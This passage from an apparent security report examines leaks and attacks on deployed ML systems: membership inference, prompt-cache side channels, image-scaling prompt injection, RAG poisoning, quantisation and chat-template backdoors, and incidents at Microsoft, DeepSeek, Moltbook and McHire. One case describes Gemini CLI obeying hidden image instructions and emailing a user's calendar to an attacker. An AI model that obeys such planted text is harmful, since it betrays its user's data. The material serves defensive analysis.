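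3. He works out the average and spread for each half, which gives him two curves.
4. He submits the claim to the insurer's classifier and converts its confidence in the same way.
5. He divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If the ratio is above a threshold he has chosen, he concludes that the insurer trained on the claim.

Suppose the converted values average 3.5 with the claim in the training data and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The insurer's classifier returns a fraud score of 0.03, so its confidence that the claim is genuine is 0.97, which converts to about 3.48. This score is about 78 times as likely if the claim was in the training data as if it was not. For a routine claim that every model classifies easily, the two curves would nearly coincide and this ratio would be close to 1.

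Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone, but only the first is dangerous. They instead measured how many members of the training data an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. Their attack caught 8.4% of members for one image classifier, 27.6% for another and 1.4% for a small language model. It used 256 shadow models trained on data from the same source as the target model's.

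### Precise scores, rounded scores and labels

In the burst-pipe example, the precision of the insurer's scores has a large effect on what the outsider learns:

| What the insurer returns | Shadow models giving this answer, with the claim | Without the claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precise score, 0.03 | – | – | 78 |
| The score rounded to one decimal place, 0.0 | 87% | 3% | 29 |
| Only the decision, "pay" | Nearly 100% | 89% | 1.1 |

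Rounding a model's confidence scores weakens the evidence of whether a record was in its training data but leaves much of it, while returning only the predicted label reveals almost nothing. Hiding only some of the scores may not help. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) points out that the original likelihood-ratio test uses only the model's confidence in the correct label, so a classifier with a hundred categories can leak as much by returning that one score as by returning all hundred.

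An outsider could still attack a model that returns only labels by submitting slightly altered claims and seeing when the decision changes. Researchers have built such attacks, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether they can identify many training records with few false alarms.

Training settings also affect how many members an attack can identify. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, used standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data too closely. On one set of images, these cut the share of members caught from 10.3% to 2.7%, with 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged. Starting from a ready-made model, as the insurer did, cut it further to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%, but on two other datasets the techniques against overfitting lowered accuracy by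 one to two percentage points.

### Setting a privacy budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record never makes any outcome more than e^ε times as likely. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The usual method limits how much each record can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise.

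The definition puts a ceiling of e^ε on the ratio in the likelihood-ratio test. Multiplying the odds that a record is a member by this ceiling gives the most an outsider could come to believe:

| Budget, ε | Highest possible ratio | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

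Jebreel and Sánchez describe a budget (ε) of 1 or less as meaningful. If the insurer set ε to 8, it could truthfully say that it used differential privacy, but the guarantee would still allow an outsider to become almost certain. Engineers have a reason to choose a loose budget, because it adds less noise, which usually makes the model more accurate.

The privacy budget ε can also apply to the wrong unit. If it covers each claim separately and a customer has filed five, the ceiling for that customer is e^(5ε), which at ε = 1 is 148 instead of 2.7.

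These figures come from the definition, not from measurements, so a model with a budget of 8 may leak far less than its guaranteed limit. The usual training method also allows a very small chance that leakage will exceed that limit.

### Token probabilities and bias controls

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Some providers show customers the probabilities of the few highest-scoring tokens. Some also let customers add a bias to a token's score, for example to discourage an unwanted word. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains how a customer can combine these features to recover the scores of all the other tokens.

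The customer adds a large bias to an unlikely token so that it appears in the list, then compares it with a reference token. The difference between the two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores. If a token with a bias of 20 appears 8 points above the reference, its original score was 12 points below. Repeating this for every token gives all the scores relative to the reference. OpenAI's service accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens.

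The complete score lists reveal part of the model because it calculates each one by multiplying its final layer, a large table of weights, by a much shorter list of internal numbers. From the score lists for enough different prompts, an outsider can work out the length of the internal list. The outsider can also recover the final layer, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

Here again, two reasonable features are unsafe when combined. A provider could block this particular method by withholding probabilities whenever a request includes a bias.

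### Prompt caches shared between customers

When two prompts begin with the same tokens, a language model repeats the same calculations for those tokens. Inference servers therefore store the results in a cache and reuse them, which saves time and memory. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), servers look up stored results by the tokens alone, regardless of which customer sent them. An unusually fast reply can therefore mean that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

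Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another account sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers measured how long the first token of the second reply took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for completely new prompts.

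The audit found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers. For its chat model, the audit found sharing only within an organisation. The researchers timed replies on their own computers and scored how well the times separated cached prompts from new ones. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

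The timings also revealed an unpublished design detail of OpenAI's embedding model. After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. The researchers used only their own prompts, so the audit proves that the leak existed but does not establish how much an attacker could have read.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, went further and reconstructed other users' prompts with an attack called PromptPeek, which uses the order of replies instead of their speed. The inference server SGLang first handles the waiting request that shares the longest opening with the cache. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests many guesses at the next token of someone's prompt, and the attacker submits them. The server answers the correct guess ahead of its turn, and the attacker then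 moves on to the next token.

| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered at least in part | Average share of the hidden text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The template (the fixed wording around a user's details) | 99% | 99% |
| The user's details and the model's reply | 98% | 91% |
| Nothing | 95% | 81% |

In one case, 60 requests were enough to learn a user's sex, age, weight and height. Recovering a whole prompt without prior knowledge took about 1,500 to 4,800 requests on average, depending on the type of prompt.

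These rates come from favourable conditions. Wu and colleagues used a single graphics processor and had only one other user sending prompts. In a separate test with simulated traffic, the attack recovered much less text once there were more than 200 users, because new requests pushed old results out of memory. The researchers did not test public cloud services, where a guess may reach a machine other than the one holding the victim's prompt.

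An attacker can also misread a cache. Testing a guess adds it to the cache, so repeating the test may produce a fast reply even if nobody else has sent that text. Even a genuine match shows only that somebody sent the text, unless the text includes a name or the attacker knows who uses a particular template.

The most direct fix is to give each customer a separate cache, but the provider loses much of the benefit of sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only text that is not sensitive. Its system handled up to 2.66 times as much work as stricter forms of separation, but its protection depends on recognising sensitive text correctly.

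Wu and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests a client can send. They also suggest moving a request forward only if its match is several tokens longer than the others, so that an attacker has to guess all of those tokens at once. With 50 plausible choices for each token, there are 6.25 million combinations of four tokens.

Giving each organisation its own cache would still leave all the insurer's policyholders sharing one, because the provider counts the insurer as a single customer. Their prompts all begin with the insurer's standing instructions, so a policyholder trying to read someone else's question would already have the opening of that prompt in place. To prevent this, the insurer would need a separate cache for each policyholder.

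### Message sizes in encrypted streams

Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the packets carrying them. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or a public Wi-Fi operator, can compare these sizes and timings with those from conversations on known topics.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this on 28 language models. For many models, their classifier separated conversations on a target topic from others almost perfectly, and it remained precise when other conversations outnumbered those on the topic by 10,000 to 1. For many models, it identified conversations on sensitive topics such as money laundering with no false positives, but it found only 5% to 20% of the conversations on those topics.

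This level of precision requires very few false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic and a test detects 10% of such conversations, it must wrongly flag fewer than one in 100,000 of the others for most of its flags to be correct. A test with no false alarms in an experiment might still produce some across a whole country's traffic.

The attack reveals a topic but not the words. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, tried adding random padding to messages, sending several tokens at a time and inserting dummy messages. Each defence made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Turning streaming off would hide the pattern of individual tokens, but customers would have to wait for the full reply, and its total size would still be visible.

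### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a membership test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. An outsider applies it to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data. The test flags 100 members and 990 non-members, so only 100 of its 1,090 positive results, or about 9%, are right. If half of the 100,000 were members, it would flag 5,000 members and 500 non-members, and about 91% of its positive results would be right.

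The test is the same in both cases, and only the base rate, the share of candidates who are members, has changed. In general, if π is the base rate, the share of positive results that are right is

π × (members caught) / [π × (members caught) + (1 − π) × (non-members flagged)]

where the two terms in round brackets are the rates of 10% and 1%. The same reasoning applies to a single record. A ratio of 78 for the burst-pipe claim seems conclusive, but if 1% of such claims are in the training data, the chance that this one is there is only 44%.

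Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes positive results look more reliable than they would be in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez also criticise researchers for setting the threshold with the target model's own training data, which a real attacker would not have. When they set the threshold that way, every positive result was right. They then set it using only shadow models, aiming to flag one non-member in 100,000:

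| Share of candidates who are members | Positives that were right: overfitted model | With techniques against overfitting | Also starting from a ready-made model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 98% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 71% |
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 49% |

The threshold transferred poorly to the better-trained models. In the middle case, the test wrongly flagged an average of 33 in 100,000 non-members, rather than 1 in 100,000, and caught only about 0.2% of members. A careless training setting therefore lets an outsider draw more conclusions and makes them more reliable.

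Chance affects which images the test flags. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the experiment 12 times with the same settings but different random choices. The test flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable, so the test is better suited to finding groups of records at risk than to proving anything about one person.

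### Test sets that made attacks look better

Several studies reported that membership inference worked well on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. It scored each attack by the chance that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. But when members and non-members came from the same collection of text, the score was below 0.6 for nearly every type of text.

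They then repeated the test on Wikipedia, still using articles from before March 2020 as members but now using articles created from August 2023 onwards as non-members. The best result for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The attack was partly detecting an article's age, since newer articles contain new names and events.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports similar differences in eight test sets of text or images. Guesses made without consulting a model beat the published attacks on these sets. A test of the insurer's classifier could go wrong in the same way if the known members were old claims and the non-members were this year's.

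One safeguard is to run the same test on a model that certainly never saw the records. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that work on tables, and counts only the extra accuracy on the target model as evidence of a leak.

Duan and colleagues give two further reasons why the attacks performed poorly. Language models usually see each training text only about once, and new texts share many phrases with old ones. On average, more than 30% of the sequences of seven word pieces in the original Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data. The idea of membership can also be too narrow, because if someone changes a few words in a training document, the attacks usually classify the edited version as a non-member, even though it may contain the same secret.

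The attacks might also have failed because they were weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 language models with up to a billion parameters to use the likelihood-ratio test. The test clearly beat guessing, but its score stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Training repeatedly on the same text raised the risk. For one model, the score rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

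Half of the candidate texts in this experiment were members of the training data. Of the 1,000 that the test rated most likely to be members, 713 were. If only 1% of candidates had been members, about 2% of texts with equally strong evidence would have been members. For many other texts, the result was close to chance and could change with the order of training. Membership inference also differs from extracting memorised text. Even the most extractable of the 713 would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90% confidence.

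Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a better attack would not settle a dispute about a commercial model. Finding out how often an attack wrongly indicates that a developer used a text would require retraining the model without that text and seeing how it behaves. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data and could rarely afford the retraining.

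Comparing the published text with unpublished alternatives does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles, but not on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the other names.

They recommend stronger forms of proof, including long passages the model reproduces word for word and hidden random codes. Suppose a publisher picks one code at random from a million possibilities and hides it in an article. If the model was not trained on the article, the chance that it ranks that code among its 10,000 most likely is at most 1%. The calculation works because the publisher chose the code at random and nobody else had a reason to copy it.

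### Who a wrong conclusion harms

A false positive can harm someone whose records are not in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a particular disease, and an employer's test wrongly indicates that a job applicant's records were used. The employer may conclude that she has the disease and reject her without giving a reason. The model has leaked nothing about her, so measures that count only correct inferences would exclude this harm.

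A woman wrongly inferred to be in a hospital's data would find the error hard to correct. The hospital could say that she is not in its data, but outsiders cannot check this while the data remain private. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies attempts by a model's owner to rebut a claim about membership.

False conclusions can also harm model developers, who may be accused of using data they never had. Jebreel and Sánchez note that unreliable tests give some protection to people whose data was in the training set, because they can plausibly deny a positive result, but add that a weak result may still give an attacker targets for further investigation.

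The test whose flags are right only 9% of the time shows why. An attacker looking for the 1,000 members among 100,000 people would have to investigate about 100 people to find one without the test, but only about 11 if he investigates just the people it flags. A blackmailer who sends threatening emails to all 1,090 flagged people loses almost nothing by including the 990 who aren't members, and he may frighten some of them as well. An insurer or employer with many applicants may likewise lose little by rejecting the wrong ones.

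## Experiments on settings that let attackers make a system give false outputs

Attackers can sometimes make a system give false outputs by exploiting an ordinary setting, without finding a weakness in the model. The setting may control how software shrinks images, who can add documents to a retrieval store, or whether outsiders can see a filter's scores. In many experiments on such settings, the model correctly processed an input that the attacker had chosen.

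### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many image models accept pictures of only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so other software shrinks larger pictures first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can make a picture that shows something different once it is shrunk. They prepared 935 pictures that each showed a sheep only after shrinking. The image services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one "sheep" or "goat". The researchers did not know these services' settings in advance, but 150 test pictures were enough to cover the likely sizes and shrinking methods.

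Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to shrinking methods that ignore most of the picture. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies single pixels at regular intervals. When it shrinks a picture from 896 to 224 pixels on each side, it uses one pixel in 16, so an attacker doesn't need to change the other 15. In general, if each side shrinks by a factor β and the method combines pixels in a window σ pixels wide, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most σ²/β².

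| Method, with its window width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pixels that matter, shrinking by 4 | Shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour (1) | 6% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear (2) | 25% | 6% |
| Bicubic (4) | 100% | 25% |

The attacker can increase β by uploading a larger picture.

A setting with the same name can be safe in one library and unsafe in another. The popular machine learning frameworks Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear shrinking by default. In TensorFlow and in OpenCV, the image library behind Caffe, the window stayed two pixels wide however large β was. In Pillow, the library behind PyTorch, the window widened as β grew, so it skipped no pixels. But programmers who used Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour by default, which was vulnerable.

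Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 pairs of pictures. It nearly always produced the label the attacker wanted, even with Pillow, where the lowest success rate was 87%. When 36 volunteers looked at the full-size pictures, they missed most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow if β was above 5. But they noticed every attack on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change so many pixels that the hidden picture showed through.

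One fix is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block. Attackers who knew about it could still force a false label, but only by visibly overwriting the original picture. Another fix is a filter that replaces the pixels the scaling method will use with typical values from the surrounding pixels. The filter stopped all the standard attacks and restored the correct label at least 99.6% of the time. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it, removes the threat and slows processing by only about 2%.

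*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that image-scaling attacks would work even on a network that resisted every slightly altered input, because the network receives an actual picture of a sheep after the system shrinks the image.

### Hidden text in pictures

In an August 2020 press release, TU Braunschweig (2020) said that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind. Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits used the method to deliver a prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a picture whose hidden instructions became readable only after Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, shrank it. The user could not preview the smaller version. The testers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links applications, and kept the default configuration, which approved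 every tool call automatically. The assistant followed the instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to an attacker's address.

Shrinking hid the instructions from the user, and automatic approval let the assistant act on them. Trail of Bits also demonstrated hidden instructions on Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and other products, but gives no success rates. The company recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the picture the model receives, and asking for confirmation before sensitive tool calls. Asking for confirmation also protects against instructions that arrive in other ways, such as in the plumber's estimate.

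The attack succeeds far more often when the picture is shrunk further. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, hid instructions in 300 textured scenes, such as dense foliage. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the text at 512 pixels a side but did report it after shrinking. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.8% at 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128 and 5.6% at 336. Keeping pictures reasonably large therefore avoids most of the danger from this version of the attack.

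Models also did not always follow the text they could read. Two web-browsing agents noticed hidden instructions in 68% and 30% of trials, but took a related harmful action in about 4%, compared with about 2% in the baseline tests. Attackers who can adjust a picture after each attempt may do better. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 84.5% for adjusted pictures and 32.1% for fixed ones, although its tests are not directly comparable with Zhao's.

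The older fix, area scaling, fails against these pictures. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%. Area scaling averages pixels, which dilutes a message stored in a few scattered ones, but Zhao's hidden letters are large patterns of light and dark that survive averaging. The researchers' detector worked better. It compares each picture with nine smaller versions and rejects the picture if text appears only in the smaller ones. This cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 harmless pictures. Against an attacker who had adapted to the detector, it cut the rate from 42.5% to 15%.

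### False documents in a retrieval store

An important setting in a system that searches documents before answering is who can add documents. Suppose the insurer's retrieval store automatically accepts everything customers upload. A swindler files a small claim and attaches a page that begins "Which number do I call about a burst pipe?" and then says the claims line moved in January to a new number, which is actually the swindler's. The next customer who asks the assistant that question may get the swindler's number. Unlike a prompt injection, the page contains a false statement rather than an instruction.

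Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, identified two conditions that a planted text has to meet:

1. The search has to find it. Copying the expected question into the text usually achieves this, because nothing resembles a question more than the question itself.
2. The model has to give the false answer after reading it. The attacker can ask another language model to write a suitable passage and test it. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

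The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. When the planted texts did not include the question, the rate fell to 69%.

The size of the store offered little protection because the model received only the five passages that best matched each question. On average, 96% of these were planted, so the model rarely had a true answer to compare with the false one.

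Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the same attack on the same questions and measured a success rate of 62%. The scoring method probably does not explain the gap, since Zou and colleagues checked their automatic scores by hand and found similar rates. When Zhang's team then added more passages containing the correct answers, the rate dropped much further. They also tested a stronger attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). It builds on planted texts that mention the true answer but call it outdated, which discredits any correct passages the model reads alongside them.

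| Attack and set of questions | Success in the original store | Success with more correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% |
| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 81% | 20% |
| Stronger attack, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% |
| Stronger attack, HotpotQA | 99% | 47% |

A fact that appears in only one document is therefore easier to falsify than one that appears in many. If every letter the insurer has sent contains its real phone number, the swindler's page has to compete with all of those letters.

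Published success rates also depend on other assumptions:

- **The search method.** Many real systems split documents into pieces and re-sort the results before the model sees them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks worked much less well under these conditions, although an attack designed for them did better. Splitting could, for example, separate the swindler's copied question from his false number.
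- **Combining two kinds of search.** In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding keyword search to a search by meaning cut one attack's success from 38% to zero in 50 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Attacks adapted to both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time.
- **The attacker's knowledge of the question.** Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, found that an attacker does not need the exact wording. For long questions, two randomly chosen words were enough to get planted texts into the results of a combined search at a rate of 39.5%. They did not test whether a model would then believe the texts.
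- **The model.** Success rates in *Semantic Chameleon* ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, so the choice of model matters even when the weakness begins elsewhere.

Filters have so far been only a partial defence. Zou and colleagues found that rewording the question or looking for unnatural text did not stop their attack. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences, and even the best, which combined detection with other changes, only reduced the damage. Sung and colleagues could remove texts that overlapped too closely with a question, but this sometimes made ordinary searches much worse, because useful documents also tend to share words with the question.

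A defence can also look better than it is if researchers count only the attacks it blocks. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compares four matched answers to each question to reveal errors that the defence introduces. It also tests planted passages that are harmless alone but misleading when combined with genuine ones.

More simply, the insurer could keep phone numbers and policy wordings in a separate store that only its staff can change, and search a customer's uploads only to answer that customer's questions about their own claims. The system would then never retrieve the swindler's page for another customer's question. A company whose store collects pages from the open web cannot restrict who writes its contents in this way, so it depends more on its search method and model.

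### Files that change a model's behaviour when it is set up

Companies often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One common method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If the values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. A dishonest supplier can first train a model to misbehave, then work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The supplier retrains the model within those limits until the full version behaves well. A buyer who tests only the full version will find nothing wrong, but compressing it brings the bad behaviour back. The remedy is to test the compressed version that will run.

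A chat template can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. The template is a short piece of text or code, often supplied with a model, that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects and marks who wrote each part. Someone who republishes a popular model could alter the template so that it adds an instruction whenever a customer mentions a payment. Comparing the model's weights with the original developer's would not reveal the change. An operator can instead compare the template with the original and inspect the final text that reaches the model.

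Both attacks follow from how the software works, which does not indicate how many such files are in circulation.

### Scores that helped researchers copy a spam filter

The security company Proofpoint sold an email filter that wrote information about its scores into email headers, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes how researchers used this information to train a copy of the filter's model, then used the copy to find messages that the original would let through. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2019-20634.

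A copy is useful because an attacker can test thousands of wordings on it without sending any emails. It is easier to build from scores than from decisions alone. If a fraudster removes a phrase from a claim and the insurer still refers it to staff, he learns little from the decision, but seeing the score drop from 0.31 to 0.24 tells him that the change helped and that he is close to the payment threshold of 0.2.

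Removing the scores from messages that outsiders can read would stop attackers from using them to copy the filter, although an attacker might still build a less accurate copy from the filter's decisions. Raff and colleagues considered no particular repair necessary, because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system. They do not report how many of the crafted messages would have reached an inbox. The case shows that leaked scores were enough to copy and fool the model, but not that the attack would defeat the whole product.

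### Whether better design can replace a more robust model

In most of these cases, an operator could reduce the danger without improving the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader argument of this kind. Many laboratory attacks rely on gradients, which show the small changes to an input that would most affect a model's output. The paper cites evidence from practice suggesting that real attackers use simpler tactics, such as guessing, because these take fewer resources and work well enough. Attackers often cannot see the model's output. On a social network, for example, a spammer may not know whether a model, a fixed rule or a human moderator removed a post.

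Researchers have paid less attention to such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 80% used standard test datasets in their experiments. Few gradient attacks have been recorded, but this is only weak evidence that they are rare, since a victim may never discover why a model made a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that more capable attackers could start attacking the model itself in future.

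Raff and colleagues turn the argument into a calculation. A robust model resists manipulated inputs but usually makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, attackers manipulate a share p of its inputs, and all of those attacks succeed. A robust model loses z in accuracy but treats manipulated inputs like any others. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model is worth having only if

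z < p × A

With an accuracy of 95% and manipulation in 1% of claims, the insurer could afford to lose at most 0.95 percentage points. But paying an invented claim may cost far more than sending an honest one for review. If mistakes on manipulated claims cost 20 times as much as others, the same reasoning gives a much higher limit:

| Share of claims that attackers manipulate | Highest acceptable loss, equal costs | Highest acceptable loss, manipulated claims cost 20 times as much |
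|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 16 points |
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 1.9 points |

Better design can make attacks rarer, which moves the insurer from the first row of the table to the second. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring users to identify themselves, adding rules written by humans, retraining regularly so that attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of decisions. These measures have costs too, but robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. The table leaves out this extra computing.

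Their case is weakest on poisoning, which they judged unrealistic for attackers without full knowledge of a system, partly because altering large amounts of data takes much effort. Later experiments undermine this judgement. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model, and Zou's attack used five texts per question. Raff's proposed safeguard, a digital signature on each approved item of data, would reveal later tampering with the insurer's policy wordings but would not help if staff approved a false document.

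Design changes also offer limited protection when attackers can study the product. Cylance sold antivirus software that anyone could install at home. Researchers took it apart, found the list it used to recognise harmless programs, and added text from that list to malicious files, which the software then classified as safe. Raff and colleagues concluded that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. They also recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others assess their models and strengthen those at highest risk, because attackers have more to gain from targeting these organisations. They advise other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, since attacking the model may become the easiest option left once they have closed the easier routes.

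## Incident reports

Most of the well-documented incidents at AI companies involved these easier routes, such as an open database or a default password. Security researchers usually found the fault first and reported what an outsider could have accessed. The main exception is a series of attacks on the computing system Ray, in which criminals took over hundreds of clusters.

### A storage link that gave away too much

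In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a download link to a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The link contained an access token. As Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains, whoever creates such a token chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. All three choices were unsafe:

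- The token covered the whole storage account instead of just the models.
- It let anyone change or delete files, although downloading a model requires only permission to read.
- It expired on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 2051.

The account also held 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage, and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, almost three years after it first appeared on GitHub.

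The permission to change files could have done more harm than the leak. The models were in a format based on pickle, so an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Wiz gives no evidence that this happened. Microsoft told The Record that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

The design of the tokens made the mistake hard to notice. The user's browser creates this type of token, so Azure has no record of it, and an administrator who inspected the account would have seen only that it was private. An administrator can cancel a token only by changing the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with that key. Logging is a separate setting for each account, so a company may be unable to find out who has used a token. Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate account,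 which would have limited the damage whatever permissions the token gave.

### Open databases at DeepSeek and Moltbook

When the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model in January 2025, the security company Wiz examined its public systems. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers found a database that anyone could send commands to without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. The insurer's monitoring software would leak similar material if its log were open to the internet rather than only to the IT department.

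DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, but this does not establish when the database became public. Wiz warned that an intruder might also have copied passwords and files from the server, but it looked only at the database's contents and did not test this.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 with a similar fault, which Wiz found within days. The site used the database service Supabase, which supplies a key that developers can safely include in a public web page if they set rules for which rows each user may read or change. Neowin reports that Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave access to the entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million agents' access tokens among the exposed data. Only about 17,000 people ran the agents,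 so the number of tokens greatly overstates the number of people affected.

Fortune (2026) reports that outsiders could also write to Moltbook's core systems. They could therefore have planted instructions in posts for other people's agents to read. A database setting at one company could thus have made agents produce false outputs even though their owners had configured them correctly.

Wiz attributes the case to "vibe coding", in which someone has an AI write an application and doesn't closely check the code. According to AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the fault was fixed within hours of Wiz's report.

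### A hiring chatbot with a default password

Most McDonald's franchisees use the recruitment site McHire, where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) describes how the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site in June 2025. They first tried prompt injection, which failed, apparently because Olivia had only a fixed set of replies. They then found a login page for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both username and password. This gave them administrator access to a test restaurant through an account that dated from 2019 or earlier.

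The account gave access only to test data, but one of the site's functions returned the record for any applicant number it received, without checking whether the user was allowed to see it. When the researchers entered a number lower than their own, they saw a stranger's contact details. A stronger password would not have fixed this flaw, because anyone with an ordinary McHire account and access to a restaurant's inbox could have exploited it. The insurer's lookup tool has the same flaw.

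The widely reported total of 64 million applicants seems to come from the researchers' own test application, which was numbered about 64,185,742. That number roughly indicates how many records existed, but one person may have several. McDonald's said the researchers viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM.

The password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it. McDonald's said Paradox fixed the problem the same day, but Carroll and Curry's timeline shows that Paradox did not confirm the full fix until the following evening.

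Paradox described the lapse as isolated. Krebs on Security (2025) disputed this, pointing to recent breaches in which thieves had obtained passwords from the company's staff in Vietnam. Replacing default passwords with strong ones does not prevent such breaches, because a stolen password works however strong it is.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray runs programs on a cluster of computers, and users often send it these programs through its control page. In August 2023, the security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported to Ray's maker, Anyscale, that Ray did not check by default who was sending the programs. The report led to CVE-2023-48022, one of five CVEs for Ray published that November. Anyscale fixed the other four but refused to treat this one as a flaw.

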